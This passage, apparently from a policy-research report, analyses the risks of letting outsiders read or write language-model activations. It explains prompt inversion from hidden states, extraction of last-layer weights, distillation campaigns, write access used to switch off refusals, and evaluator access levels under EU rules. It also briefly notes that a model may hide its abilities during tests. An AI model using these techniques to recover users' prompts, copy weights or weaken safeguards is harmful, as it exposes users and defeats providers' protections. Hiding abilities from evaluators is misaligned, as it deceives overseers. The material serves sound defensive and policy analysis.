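Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt their approach while keeping the weights secret. This seems right, but a company would have to change some parts of NDIF that are harmless only because the models are public. NNsight needs a description of the model's layers, which would reveal the design of a closed model, so a company could instead number the layers and reveal nothing else about them. NDIF also lets users work with a copy of the weights, so a company would have to block any operation that reads them.

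The company would then have to decide which results may leave the server. NDIF lets researchers save any value. A closed provider could allow averages over many prompts, a probe's accuracy or one number per layer, and refuse requests for whole hidden states. It would also need to track what each user collects over time, since many small results can be combined into a large one. These limits would still allow the layer-by-layer comparison of a plain request and a jailbreak, which returns only 80 numbers.

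## Can activations reveal what users typed?

A language model's hidden states usually contain enough information to recover the prompt, often word for word. Reconstructing text this way is called inversion. It reveals nothing new to researchers who send their own prompts to an API, but it puts customers at risk when a company gives a third party the activations from their conversations. For example, a company might want an outside auditor to check whether a jailbreak probe raises false alarms in real conversations. Even if the company deletes the text and hands over only the hidden states, an auditor who can invert them has in effect received the conversations.

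*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has permission to see the activations and does the job as agreed, but keeps a copy and tries to invert it later. It also considers split inference, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the rest. Most research on inversion is about split inference. The server receives the same kind of data as the auditor, but it usually has the model's weights, which an auditor of a closed model does not.

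### Does every prompt produce different activations?

Inversion is a search for the prompt whose activations best match the ones observed:

recovered prompt = the x' for which the distance between h_l(x') and h_l(x) is smallest

Here x is the unknown prompt and h_l gives the hidden states after layer l. A perfect match doesn't show that we have found x if other inputs would match just as well. In the two-pixel network, (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give hidden values of (2, 0), so nobody could tell from those values which one the camera recorded.

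Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts give a language model different hidden states at the last token with probability 1. The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights, like a line drawn on a plane. It can't be zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different hidden states. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of landing exactly on the thin set, and the usual training steps don't move them onto it.

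The team also compared 100,000 prompts in each of several models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two with the same last-token hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no identical hidden states in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few identical states. The prompts hardest to tell apart also became harder to separate as prompts got longer. The theorem covers text models, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether it extends to vision models.

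### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

A unique answer may still be hard to find, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. But a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then fixes that token and moves on to the second. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 2 million trials.

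SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small, in an average of 28 seconds each. Prompts of 10 tokens from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B took about nine minutes, and SIPIT tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

The basic method works without the weights, which are needed only to compute gradients. An auditor who can submit prompts to an API and see the resulting hidden states could, in principle, run the search through the API. Trying tokens at random would take about 50,000 requests per token, which a provider should notice. A second language model that guesses likely next words could greatly reduce this number, so keeping the weights secret isn't a complete defence.

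SIPIT needs the hidden state of every token at one layer. The theorem implies that the last token's hidden state is enough to identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that state alone to future work. A provider can therefore make exact recovery harder by releasing only the last token's state. This may not protect the prompt's general meaning, since Dong and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed text from a single list of numbers summarising it.

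Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should be subject to the same data-protection rules as the prompts that produced them. If they are right, a company that deletes users' prompts but keeps the hidden states hasn't really deleted the prompts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but that argument was about training data and doesn't settle the question for hidden states.

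### Searching with the weights

Dong and colleagues tested inversion on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In the attack that uses the model's weights, they searched for all the tokens at once. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can start with arbitrary embeddings and use gradients to adjust them until the resulting hidden states match the observed ones. The attacker then replaces each embedding with the token whose own embedding is nearest.

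This worked well on early layers but failed on deeper ones, where the gradients became enormous. For deeper layers, the team built each embedding from a fixed set of about 4,000 directions and limited the size of its values, which kept the search stable.

They scored the results with a token-match F1, which penalises both wrong and missing tokens. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 of 86.88 out of 100. Many errors, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", did little to change the meaning, but some recovered text also contained stray foreign words.

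The search perfectly recovered 50% to 64% of long programming prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder, but none from Llama 3. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because the two models compute attention differently, but they did not test this.

### Translating without the weights

An auditor of a closed model is more likely to invert hidden states by training a second model to translate them back into text. The auditor sends the closed model their own prompts, records the hidden states, and trains the second model on these pairs. They can then use it on hidden states from real users' prompts. Dong and colleagues trained such a model on about 9,500 general-purpose examples, which an auditor could easily collect. It reached an F1 of up to 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

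The translator does best when users write about topics similar to those in its training examples. On Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 90.75 on mental health questions but only 60.44 on programming problems. It also makes different mistakes from the search. Its output reads smoothly but can leave out whole sentences, which a reader might not notice.

This attack depends on access to the same layer's activations for both prompts the auditor chose and real traffic. A provider could offer raw activations for the auditor's own prompts and return only scores or summaries for everyone else's.

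### Are some layers safer?

Dong and colleagues' search worked less well on the last layer, where the model has finished processing the prompt and is about to choose the next word. It perfectly recovered 53% of short prompts to Llama 2 7B from the second layer, but only 4% from the last.

But a token-by-token search can recover text from the last layer. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 small, and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidates per token. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a sample of 100 and was at least 27 times as fast. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so these figures don't show how long the attack would take on a large model, but they suggest that the 4% reflects a weakness in the search rather than missing information.

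In the same study, most of the errors were in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, because their embeddings are close together. Names, technical terms and numbers, which are often the sensitive parts of a prompt, were much easier to recover. The attacker can also check the recovered text without knowing the original, by running it through the model and comparing hidden states. The mismatch in hidden states was about ten billion times larger for prompts recovered with an error than for those recovered perfectly.

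Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, studied what makes individual layers harder to invert. An attacker's match to a layer's output is never perfect, and the layer is harder to invert if this small error grows more when the attacker works back to the input. An output error of 0.1 becomes an input error of 0.2 if the layer halves its input, but only 0.01 if the layer multiplies its input by ten.

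By their measure, resistance to inversion ranged from 0.116 to 5.281 within one small model, and the same type of layer could be resistant in one model and weak in another. Their check on this measure is hard to interpret because they expected removing a resistant layer to make the input easier to recover, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign. A provider shouldn't use this measure to choose which layers to release.

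Their evidence on depth is clearer. They set half the activations to zero to make recovery harder, then attacked progressively deeper layers of Qwen3 0.6B. The share of prompt tokens recovered fell from 98.9% after two blocks of layers to 69.8% after seven. An attacker who recovers 70% of the tokens will still usually understand the prompt.

### Can noise hide the text?

Encrypting activations in transit does not protect users' text from the auditor, who has to decrypt the activations to use them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, acknowledge the same limit for the server in split inference. The alternative is to distort the activations enough to hide the text while keeping them useful.

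Dong and colleagues tested four ways of damaging activations against their translator, using the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. They measured how useful the damaged activations remained by running the rest of the model on them and scoring its answers on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%.

**Quantisation** stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which slightly changes the activations. At 4 bits, the model's MMLU score fell from 65% to 62%, and the translator's F1 fell only slightly, from 88.77 to 88.57.

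**Dropout** sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Setting 70% or more of them to zero brought the model's MMLU score close to chance, but the recovered text was still fairly similar in meaning to the original.

**Noise** added to the input embeddings showed the same pattern. At a noise level of 0.01, the MMLU score fell below 40% while recovery was almost unaffected. Levels of 0.05 and above stopped the translator but also reduced the model to guessing.

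**Differential privacy** is a mathematical guarantee that the released data would look much the same whatever the input was. For any two inputs, the probability of releasing a given result can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of

(largest possible difference between two inputs) / ε

In one test, Dong and colleagues limited each activation to between −200 and 200, so a single value could differ by up to 400. With ε = 5,000, the average noise is 400 / 5,000 = 0.08. The model lost only a little accuracy at this setting, but the translator worked as well as before, as expected, because a factor of e^5,000 is too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. A setting of ε = 1 would give real protection, but the average noise would be 400, twice the largest value an activation could have.

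Noise stopped the search that used the weights, even at the weakest privacy setting tested. A company that tested only that attack would have wrongly concluded its activations were safe.

Fan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They altered the activations after the fifth block of Qwen3 0.6B, tried to recover the prompts with their own search, and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers from 0 to 4.

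| Protection | Prompt tokens recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak noise (0.0001) | 98.5% | 3.16 |
| Moderate noise (0.1) | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Strong noise (1) | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| Smallest 50% of activations set to zero | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| Smallest 90% set to zero | 22.6% | 1.62 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 2.4% | 2.34 |

On Falcon3 1B, strong noise ruined the answers and the attacker still recovered 68% of the tokens.

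PriPert, Fan and colleagues' own defence, was the best of these. It uses gradients to choose which activations to remove so that the attacker's reconstruction is as inaccurate as possible. It worked less well on Falcon3 1B, where removing half the activations left 45.8% of the tokens recoverable and cut answer quality to 1.19. Fan and colleagues consider their attack adaptive because its distance measure gives little weight to zeros. An attacker who trained a translator on activations altered by PriPert might do better.

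### Would the noise also hide attacks?

No published work seems to measure how privacy noise affects the detection of adversarial inputs. Dong and colleagues measured general knowledge instead, and Fan and colleagues measured answer quality. Two related papers study other uses of noise. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds noise to safety classifiers to protect the people in their training data, rather than the person typing. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) adds noise to jailbreak prompts to make the model refuse them.

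The split-inference results may be too pessimistic for an auditor. In split inference, the server has to finish the computation with the noisy activations. A provider could instead use the clean activations to answer the user and add noise only to the auditor's copy. Only the probe would then have to work on noisy activations, and it has to detect just one property of the prompt rather than write a coherent reply.

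A probe that averages its scores over many tokens could tolerate a lot of noise. If the noise in each token's score is independent, averaging over 1,000 tokens reduces it by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). An attacker who wants the exact text must identify each token separately, so averaging helps them less. But in Google's tests, averaging probes missed almost all of the long attacks. The probe Google selected averages over windows of ten tokens, which reduces the noise by a factor of only about 3. It then uses the highest window score, which would favour windows where noise had raised the score.

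The provider would also have to add the noise once and reuse the result. If an auditor could request the same activations 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging the copies would remove 90% of the noise.

A useful experiment would be to train a jailbreak probe and a translator on activations with the same noise, then increase the noise step by step. If the translator failed well before the probe, providers could share noisy activations from real traffic with less risk to their users. The results would have to include the share of attacks the probe misses at a low false-alarm rate, not just its AUROC.

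## Do exposed activations help people copy or attack the model?

Activations depend on the model's weights, so an API that returns them can also reveal information about the model. The clearest example is the last layer, whose weights can be calculated by anyone who sees its inputs and outputs. It is less certain how much activations would help someone imitate the rest of the model or attack it, because most of the evidence concerns text and logits.

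### The algebra of the last layer

A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state by a table of weights:

z = W·h

Here h has d numbers, z has one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and W has a row of d weights for each token. Take a tiny model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of W are (1, 2) for "yes", (3, 0) for "no" and (1, 1) for "maybe". If one prompt gives the hidden state (1, 1) and another gives (2, 1), the logits are

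W·(1, 1) = (3, 3, 2)

W·(2, 1) = (4, 6, 3)

Suppose an outsider sees only the logits. In this model, the "maybe" logit always equals half the "yes" logit plus a sixth of the "no" logit, so the outsider can infer that the model computes all three from only two hidden values. With a real model, the outsider collects lists of logits from different prompts until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists needed is d.

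The logits do not reveal the weights themselves. If someone doubled the first weight in every row and halved the first number in every hidden state, all the logits would stay the same. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

W·h = (W·G)·(G^(-1)·h)

so an outsider with only logits can find W·G but can't tell what G is.

Hidden states remove this ambiguity. Let w_1 and w_2 be the unknown weights for "yes". The two prompts give

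w_1 + w_2 = 3

2w_1 + w_2 = 4

so w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 2. The same method gives the other rows. For any d, the outsider needs d independent hidden states, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With these as the columns of a matrix H and the matching logits as the columns of Z, Z = W·H and therefore

W = Z·H^(-1)

In the example, H has rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (−1, 2) and (1, −1). Multiplying the "yes" row of Z, (3, 4), by the inverse gives (−3 + 4, 6 − 4) = (1, 2), as before.

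A single prompt would have shown only that w_1 + w_2 = 3, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*. They designed a system that splits a model's computation between a provider and a customer, and warn that a customer who collects enough inputs and outputs of a multiplication step can solve for that step's weights.

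A provider can't realistically prevent this by limiting the amount of data. Every token supplies a pair of h and z, so nine prompts of 1,000 tokens could be enough for a model with 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, though rounding errors might require a few more. A more practical defence would be to avoid returning the last hidden state together with complete logits.

The provider could also multiply every hidden state by the same secret rotation R before releasing it. The outsider would then recover W·R^(-1) instead of W. Rotation preserves the distances between hidden states, and a linear probe can learn from rotated states just as well, so many detectors would still work. But the rotated weights would also work in a copy, as long as the copy's hidden states had the same rotation.

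### The attack on commercial models in 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the logits-only method on five OpenAI models. The API returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. By changing this setting between requests, the team could bring other tokens into the top five and reconstruct the complete list of logits.

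| Model | Numbers in each hidden state | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering W, up to an unknown G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the test and confirmed that all five sizes were correct, but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after the team corrected for G. Google's PaLM 2 was also vulnerable. After the team reported the problem, both companies changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the paper suggests is to refuse requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, since the attack costs a tenth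 as much with both.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, which has 8,192 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, W has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning W, but they considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model of this kind.

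An API that returned raw hidden states would directly reveal d, because each hidden state is a list of d numbers. Charnock and colleagues include d among the sensitive design details that grey-box access can expose.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) later repeated the attack on a toy model with 64 numbers in each hidden state. The attack still found this size when the noise was about as large as the logits themselves. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, so noise protected the weights but not the size. The experiment also confirmed that an outsider can narrow G down to a rotation, because the model rescales every hidden state to the same length before the last layer. The outsider can't work out which rotation it is from the logits alone.

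### Why are deeper layers harder to recover?

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, because the rest of the model is non-linear. The two-pixel network shows the problem on a small scale. Its first hidden value is max(0, left − right), so the true weights are 1 and −1. An outsider who sees that the input (3, 1) gives 2 and (1, 3) gives 0 learns only that

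3w_1 + w_2 = 2

w_1 + 3w_2 ≤ 0

The second line is an inequality because the network replaces every negative total with zero, which hides how negative the total was. The weights 0.8 and −0.4 fit both lines as well as the true weights do. In this example, one more input with a positive result would be enough to determine the true weights. But a layer of a language model has several multiplications with non-linear steps between them, and the hidden states before and after the layer do not show the intermediate results.

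Some weights may be impossible to recover from ordinary inputs. In another of Khilar's toy models, the inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without affecting any output, because those weights acted only on directions in which the inputs never varied. Khilar could also add two hidden units that cancelled each other out, so nobody could tell from the outputs how many units the layer had.

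Khilar concludes that the attack stops at the last layer because the outputs lack the necessary information, not because nobody has found the right technique. This is convincing for the toy model, but Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work. Khilar also assumes that the attacker sees only outputs. An API that returned activations from every layer would supply some of the missing information. And an attacker who wants a working copy doesn't need weights that never affect an output.

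Two kinds of access would make it much easier to recover the exact weights. The first is read access to the values inside each layer. Huang and colleagues' warning applies to every matrix multiplication, so an outsider who saw the input and output of each one could solve for the weights one matrix at a time, as in the last layer. A service as flexible as NDIF would in principle allow this on a closed model unless the provider limited what it returned. Returning only the hidden states between layers would reveal less.

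The other is write access. An outsider who could set the three-token model's final hidden state to (1, 0) would get the logits (1, 3, 1), the first column of W. Setting it to (0, 1) would give the second. Deeper in the model, write access would let the outsider try directions that ordinary inputs never use. It would also remove one obstacle that Carlini and colleagues describe. Older attacks copied small image-style networks almost exactly by making tiny changes to the input and measuring the effect. This doesn't work with tokens but could work with hidden states. Other obstacles would remain, including the size of language models and the limited precision of their outputs.

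### Could activations make imitation cheaper?

A competitor usually doesn't need a model's original weights to copy it. The competitor can use distillation, which means training a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. AI companies commonly use the same method to make smaller versions of their own models.

A student that learns from text gets one target for each token, the token that the teacher chose. With logits, it also learns how likely the teacher considered every alternative. With activations, it could have a target at every layer:

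total error = (error in the tokens) + c × (sum over layers of the squared distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states)

The constant c sets how much the hidden states count. If the student's lists are shorter than the teacher's, training can include a matrix that converts between them. If the student has the same number and size of layers as the teacher, the developer could train each layer separately, using the teacher's hidden states before and after that layer as example inputs and outputs. The main reason to expect activations to make copying cheaper is that learning 80 short computations, one per layer, should be easier than learning one long computation from its final result.

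Distillation through APIs is already happening on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed a much larger campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Each request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies recommended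 that American companies subtly alter their replies to suspected copiers.

The campaigns collected text, including written reasoning, from services that don't return hidden states, so none of this is evidence about activations. If anything, the campaigns show that competitors can learn a lot from a model without seeing its internals.

Activations are partly comparable to reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because both record intermediate steps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) argues that traces are a much richer source of training data for a student model than final replies, which give only the end of the teacher model's work. A developer can train almost any language model on a trace because it is text, but one model's hidden states don't directly fit another model.

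The benefit of a richer source may also shrink with further training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, small models trained with the help of reasoning summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini performed about as well as models trained on full traces. Providers show these short summaries in place of the full traces. The small models had at most 3 billion weights, so larger ones might behave differently. If the result also applied to activations, hiding them would protect a model less than the simple argument implies, because a copier could make up much of the difference through reinforcement learning.

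Logits are closer to activations than text is. According to *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026), existing defences dealt only with student models that learn from text, and distillation from logits was largely unexplored. Its own defence passes the logits through a learned matrix that removes information useful to a student while keeping the answers accurate. A provider might try something similar with activations, but would need to check that the matrix didn't also remove the signs of an attack.

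The amount of data would limit copying through activations. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, hidden states from every layer for 151 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total almost 200 petabytes. Downloading them at 60 MB per second would take more than a century, and downloading just one layer would still take over a year. A copier might need far fewer examples if each one improved the student model more, but a provider could set a download limit that allows enough data for training probes and is still far below what these campaigns collected.

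### Would activations help attackers?

An attacker who sees only a refusal learns little about how to improve the prompt. Activations could show that a new wording had weakened the refusal signal even though the model still refused, so the attacker would know which changes to keep. Activations could also help the attacker test prompts against a homemade copy of the provider's detector without alerting the provider.

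Attackers already use partial access to models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes grey-box jailbreaks that rely on logprobs and don't need weights or gradients. But read access to activations does not provide gradients, which the strongest white-box attacks use.

An attacker could fill this gap indirectly by copying the model, using the copy's gradients to build an attack, and trying that attack on the original. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, attacks carried over far more often when the networks arranged their features similarly. A copy trained to match the original's hidden states might therefore be more useful for preparing attacks than one trained on text. Because the networks were small, this result is only a reason to test the idea on language models.

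People who favour more access reply that secrecy is a weak defence. Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw they found "exists whether or not we report on it". A separate team, Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren, discovered the same flaw at about the same time, which suggests that hiding such a flaw doesn't keep it from attackers for long. Keeping a detector's settings secret may not help much either, since altered images that evaded one Mahalanobis detector also evaded another fitted to different data.

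Another reply is that attackers can already study the activations and gradients of open-weight models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that white-box attacks typically apply to these models, because attackers can run and change them on their own computers. This is a good argument for exposing activations from a model that anyone can download, but it is weaker for a closed model that is more capable than any open model, or that has its own probes, which attackers can't examine elsewhere.

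Defenders also need to find weaknesses before attackers do. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025) as evidence that evaluators can test a model's safety more effectively with access to its internal state than with queries alone. But the same evidence suggests that activations would help attackers, who also look for inputs that make the model misbehave. The case for access therefore depends on who receives it and whether the provider fixes the weaknesses they find.

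### Have researchers measured the difference?

Two comparisons of open and closed models support secrecy less than they first seem to. In *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), jailbreaks typically succeeded more often on open-weight models than on closed ones, but the paper attributes this to the closed services' content filters, which blocked some of the attacks. Success rates also varied among closed models, at 21% for OpenAI's o1, 28% for GPT-5 and much higher for Grok-3, although attackers had only black-box access to all three.

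*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, tested the same black-box attacks on closed and open models. The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on closed models and 36.8% of the time on open ones, but they turned a harmless response into a harmful one at almost the same rate, 20.4% for closed models and 21.2% for open ones. The higher success rate on open models came largely from requests that those models answered even without an attack. Some attacks also made harmful answers less likely. Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to only 24.8% on average after the attacks rewrote them.

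Neither comparison measures the effect of access. The models differed in their training and filters, and the attackers in the *SoK* comparison did not use the open models' internals. A proper test would give equally skilled attackers the same model and number of attempts, and change only what the API returns, from text alone to logprobs to activations. The nearest results come from tests of detectors for adversarial images. These detectors often failed once attackers took them into account, but the tests varied what the attackers knew about the defence rather than what an API returned.

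### Which kinds of access carry the most risk?

The strength of the evidence varies with the kind of access.

| What outsiders receive | Evidence that it helps copying | Evidence that it helps attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logits | Demonstrated on commercial models, for the last layer | Attackers use logprobs, but the comparisons above don't measure the benefit |
| Last hidden state and complete logits | Follows from the algebra, for the last layer | Argument only |
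| Hidden states from other layers | Argument only | Argument only |
| Write access | Follows from the algebra for the last layer, argument for the rest | Demonstrated on open-weight models |
| Scores from a probe | Argument only, and the risk is probably small | Indirect evidence from image detectors |

Write access is the most dangerous for attacks because it can itself act as a jailbreak. It did so when Prakash and colleagues switched off features that contributed to refusal. A public API that allowed this on a closed model would let customers weaken its refusals without finding a clever prompt. The provider could still check the replies with a separate filter, or return a measurement instead of the model's text.

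Scores reveal much less about the model than activations do, but they give an attacker a precise way to measure progress against one defence. An ordinary customer may already learn whether the system blocked a request, and a score also shows how close the request came to passing. The provider could reduce this advantage by rounding the scores or returning only a verdict.

Releasing both scores and raw activations is riskier than releasing either alone. A linear probe computes w·h + b and converts the result into a probability, a step that anyone can reverse. An outsider who had the hidden state and exact score for d + 1 suitable tokens could solve for w and b, just as in the calculation of W. For a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, this would again take about nine prompts of 1,000 tokens. The outsider could then score any hidden state privately. A provider that offers raw activations for research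 should therefore protect its service with a different, unpublished probe, or at least withhold that probe's exact scores.

The distillation campaigns give some support for limiting the riskier kinds of access to vetted users. On a public service, an organisation that can open thousands of accounts can easily get around limits on how much each customer can collect. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Vetting would make this harder, but a vetted researcher could still leak data or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely and recommend precautions such as temporary accounts and records of what each evaluator did. They base this on practice in other industries, not on measurements of how safe vetted access to activations would be.

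## Who can get access to activations today, and on what terms?

Anyone can read the activations of an open-weight model, on their own hardware or through a free service such as NDIF. For the leading closed models, the owner usually decides who gets access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed the access that companies had given outside evaluators. They found examples of access to fine-tuning, logprobs and written reasoning, but no case of evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to demand much more access.

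### What did researchers ask for?

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers about the access they needed. Seven of the papers were about robustness, which includes resistance to adversarial inputs. Two used models built by the researchers' own organisations, three used open-source models, one used an API and one used a mixture. Bucknall and Trager concluded that robustness research depended mainly on fine-tuning and gradients. Seven papers are a small sample, though, and all came out well before Google and Anthropic published their work on probes.

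Seven of the interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said access helped determine which projects they took on. The interviewees disagreed about whether an API could support research on a model's internals without revealing sensitive numbers. One thought researchers could map where a model processes a piece of information without seeing the activations. Another thought even this mapping would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

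Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders, with five main features:

- information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- logits, and a choice of methods for picking the next token
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

They left out activations because activations are sensitive and the methods that used them were still immature. The second reason is weaker now that Anthropic has run a probe on a month of real traffic. On sensitivity, they warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could fairly easily approximate a model's weights. An API that returned only the hidden states between layers would carry less risk than comprehensive access, because those states reveal less than the values inside each layer.

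Keeping old versions available would also help people who study probes, since they may have to start again when a model changes.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including everything in the level before. They match the levels to three phrases in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

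| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, read its raw reasoning, test versions without safety training or filters | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it picks tokens, see logprobs and the safety filters' responses | "The state of the art" | Large jumps in capability |
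| AL3 | See and change activations, see gradients and all logits, examine the safety filters directly | "More innovative" | Cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation |

The levels also differ in how much time and information evaluators get. At AL1, evaluators get at least 20 business days and a summary of the topics in the training data. At AL3, they get more time, a detailed breakdown of the data, and full reports of the company's own tests.

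It is unclear which access level includes read access to activations. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access and describe AL2 as the grey-box level, but their detailed list for AL2 omits activations, which first appear at AL3. A later report from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three levels and puts "selected activations" in AL2. A company that agrees to AL2 could therefore reasonably claim that it has not promised any activations.

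The Code seems to leave companies a lot of freedom. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum it requires, which would allow a company to comply without showing anyone activations. They add that companies may offer activations to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test. In the RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the Code as covering access to internal components "where appropriate". Both groups point out that the Code does not define appropriate access.

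Companies can also avoid the Code's requirements by showing that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign don't always need outside evaluators. An online encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

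### What can the European Commission demand?

The AI Act gives the European Commission a power that does not depend on the Code. According to the current text on the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, including those behind the main chatbots. It can do so to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if it lacks the information to judge, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a provider that refuses.

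Article 92 does not specify what the API has to return. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, gives more detail. The Commission may ask for:

- the source code and the weights
- access to the computers that run the model
- permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model
- any level of access that the company's own employees have

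The regulation doesn't mention activations, but they are part of a model's state while it runs. The third item therefore appears to cover both read and write access, and the fourth would cover activations at any company whose employees can study them. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would presumably have to explain why it needed activations rather than outputs. Investigating whether a company's jailbreak probe works would be a good reason.

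The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, which is the only way the regulation gives outsiders access. Researchers can't use this route to study topics of their own choice, and must keep confidential information secret. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the most experienced organisations, since companies usually give evaluators access under a contract or similar agreement.

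### What have companies given outsiders?

**OpenAI.** Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI documents from 2023 as evidence that the company had offered logprobs and fine-tuning on custom data. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated an OpenAI model with access to its chain of thought. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. In 2026, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards before release, according to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post that argues for wider access.

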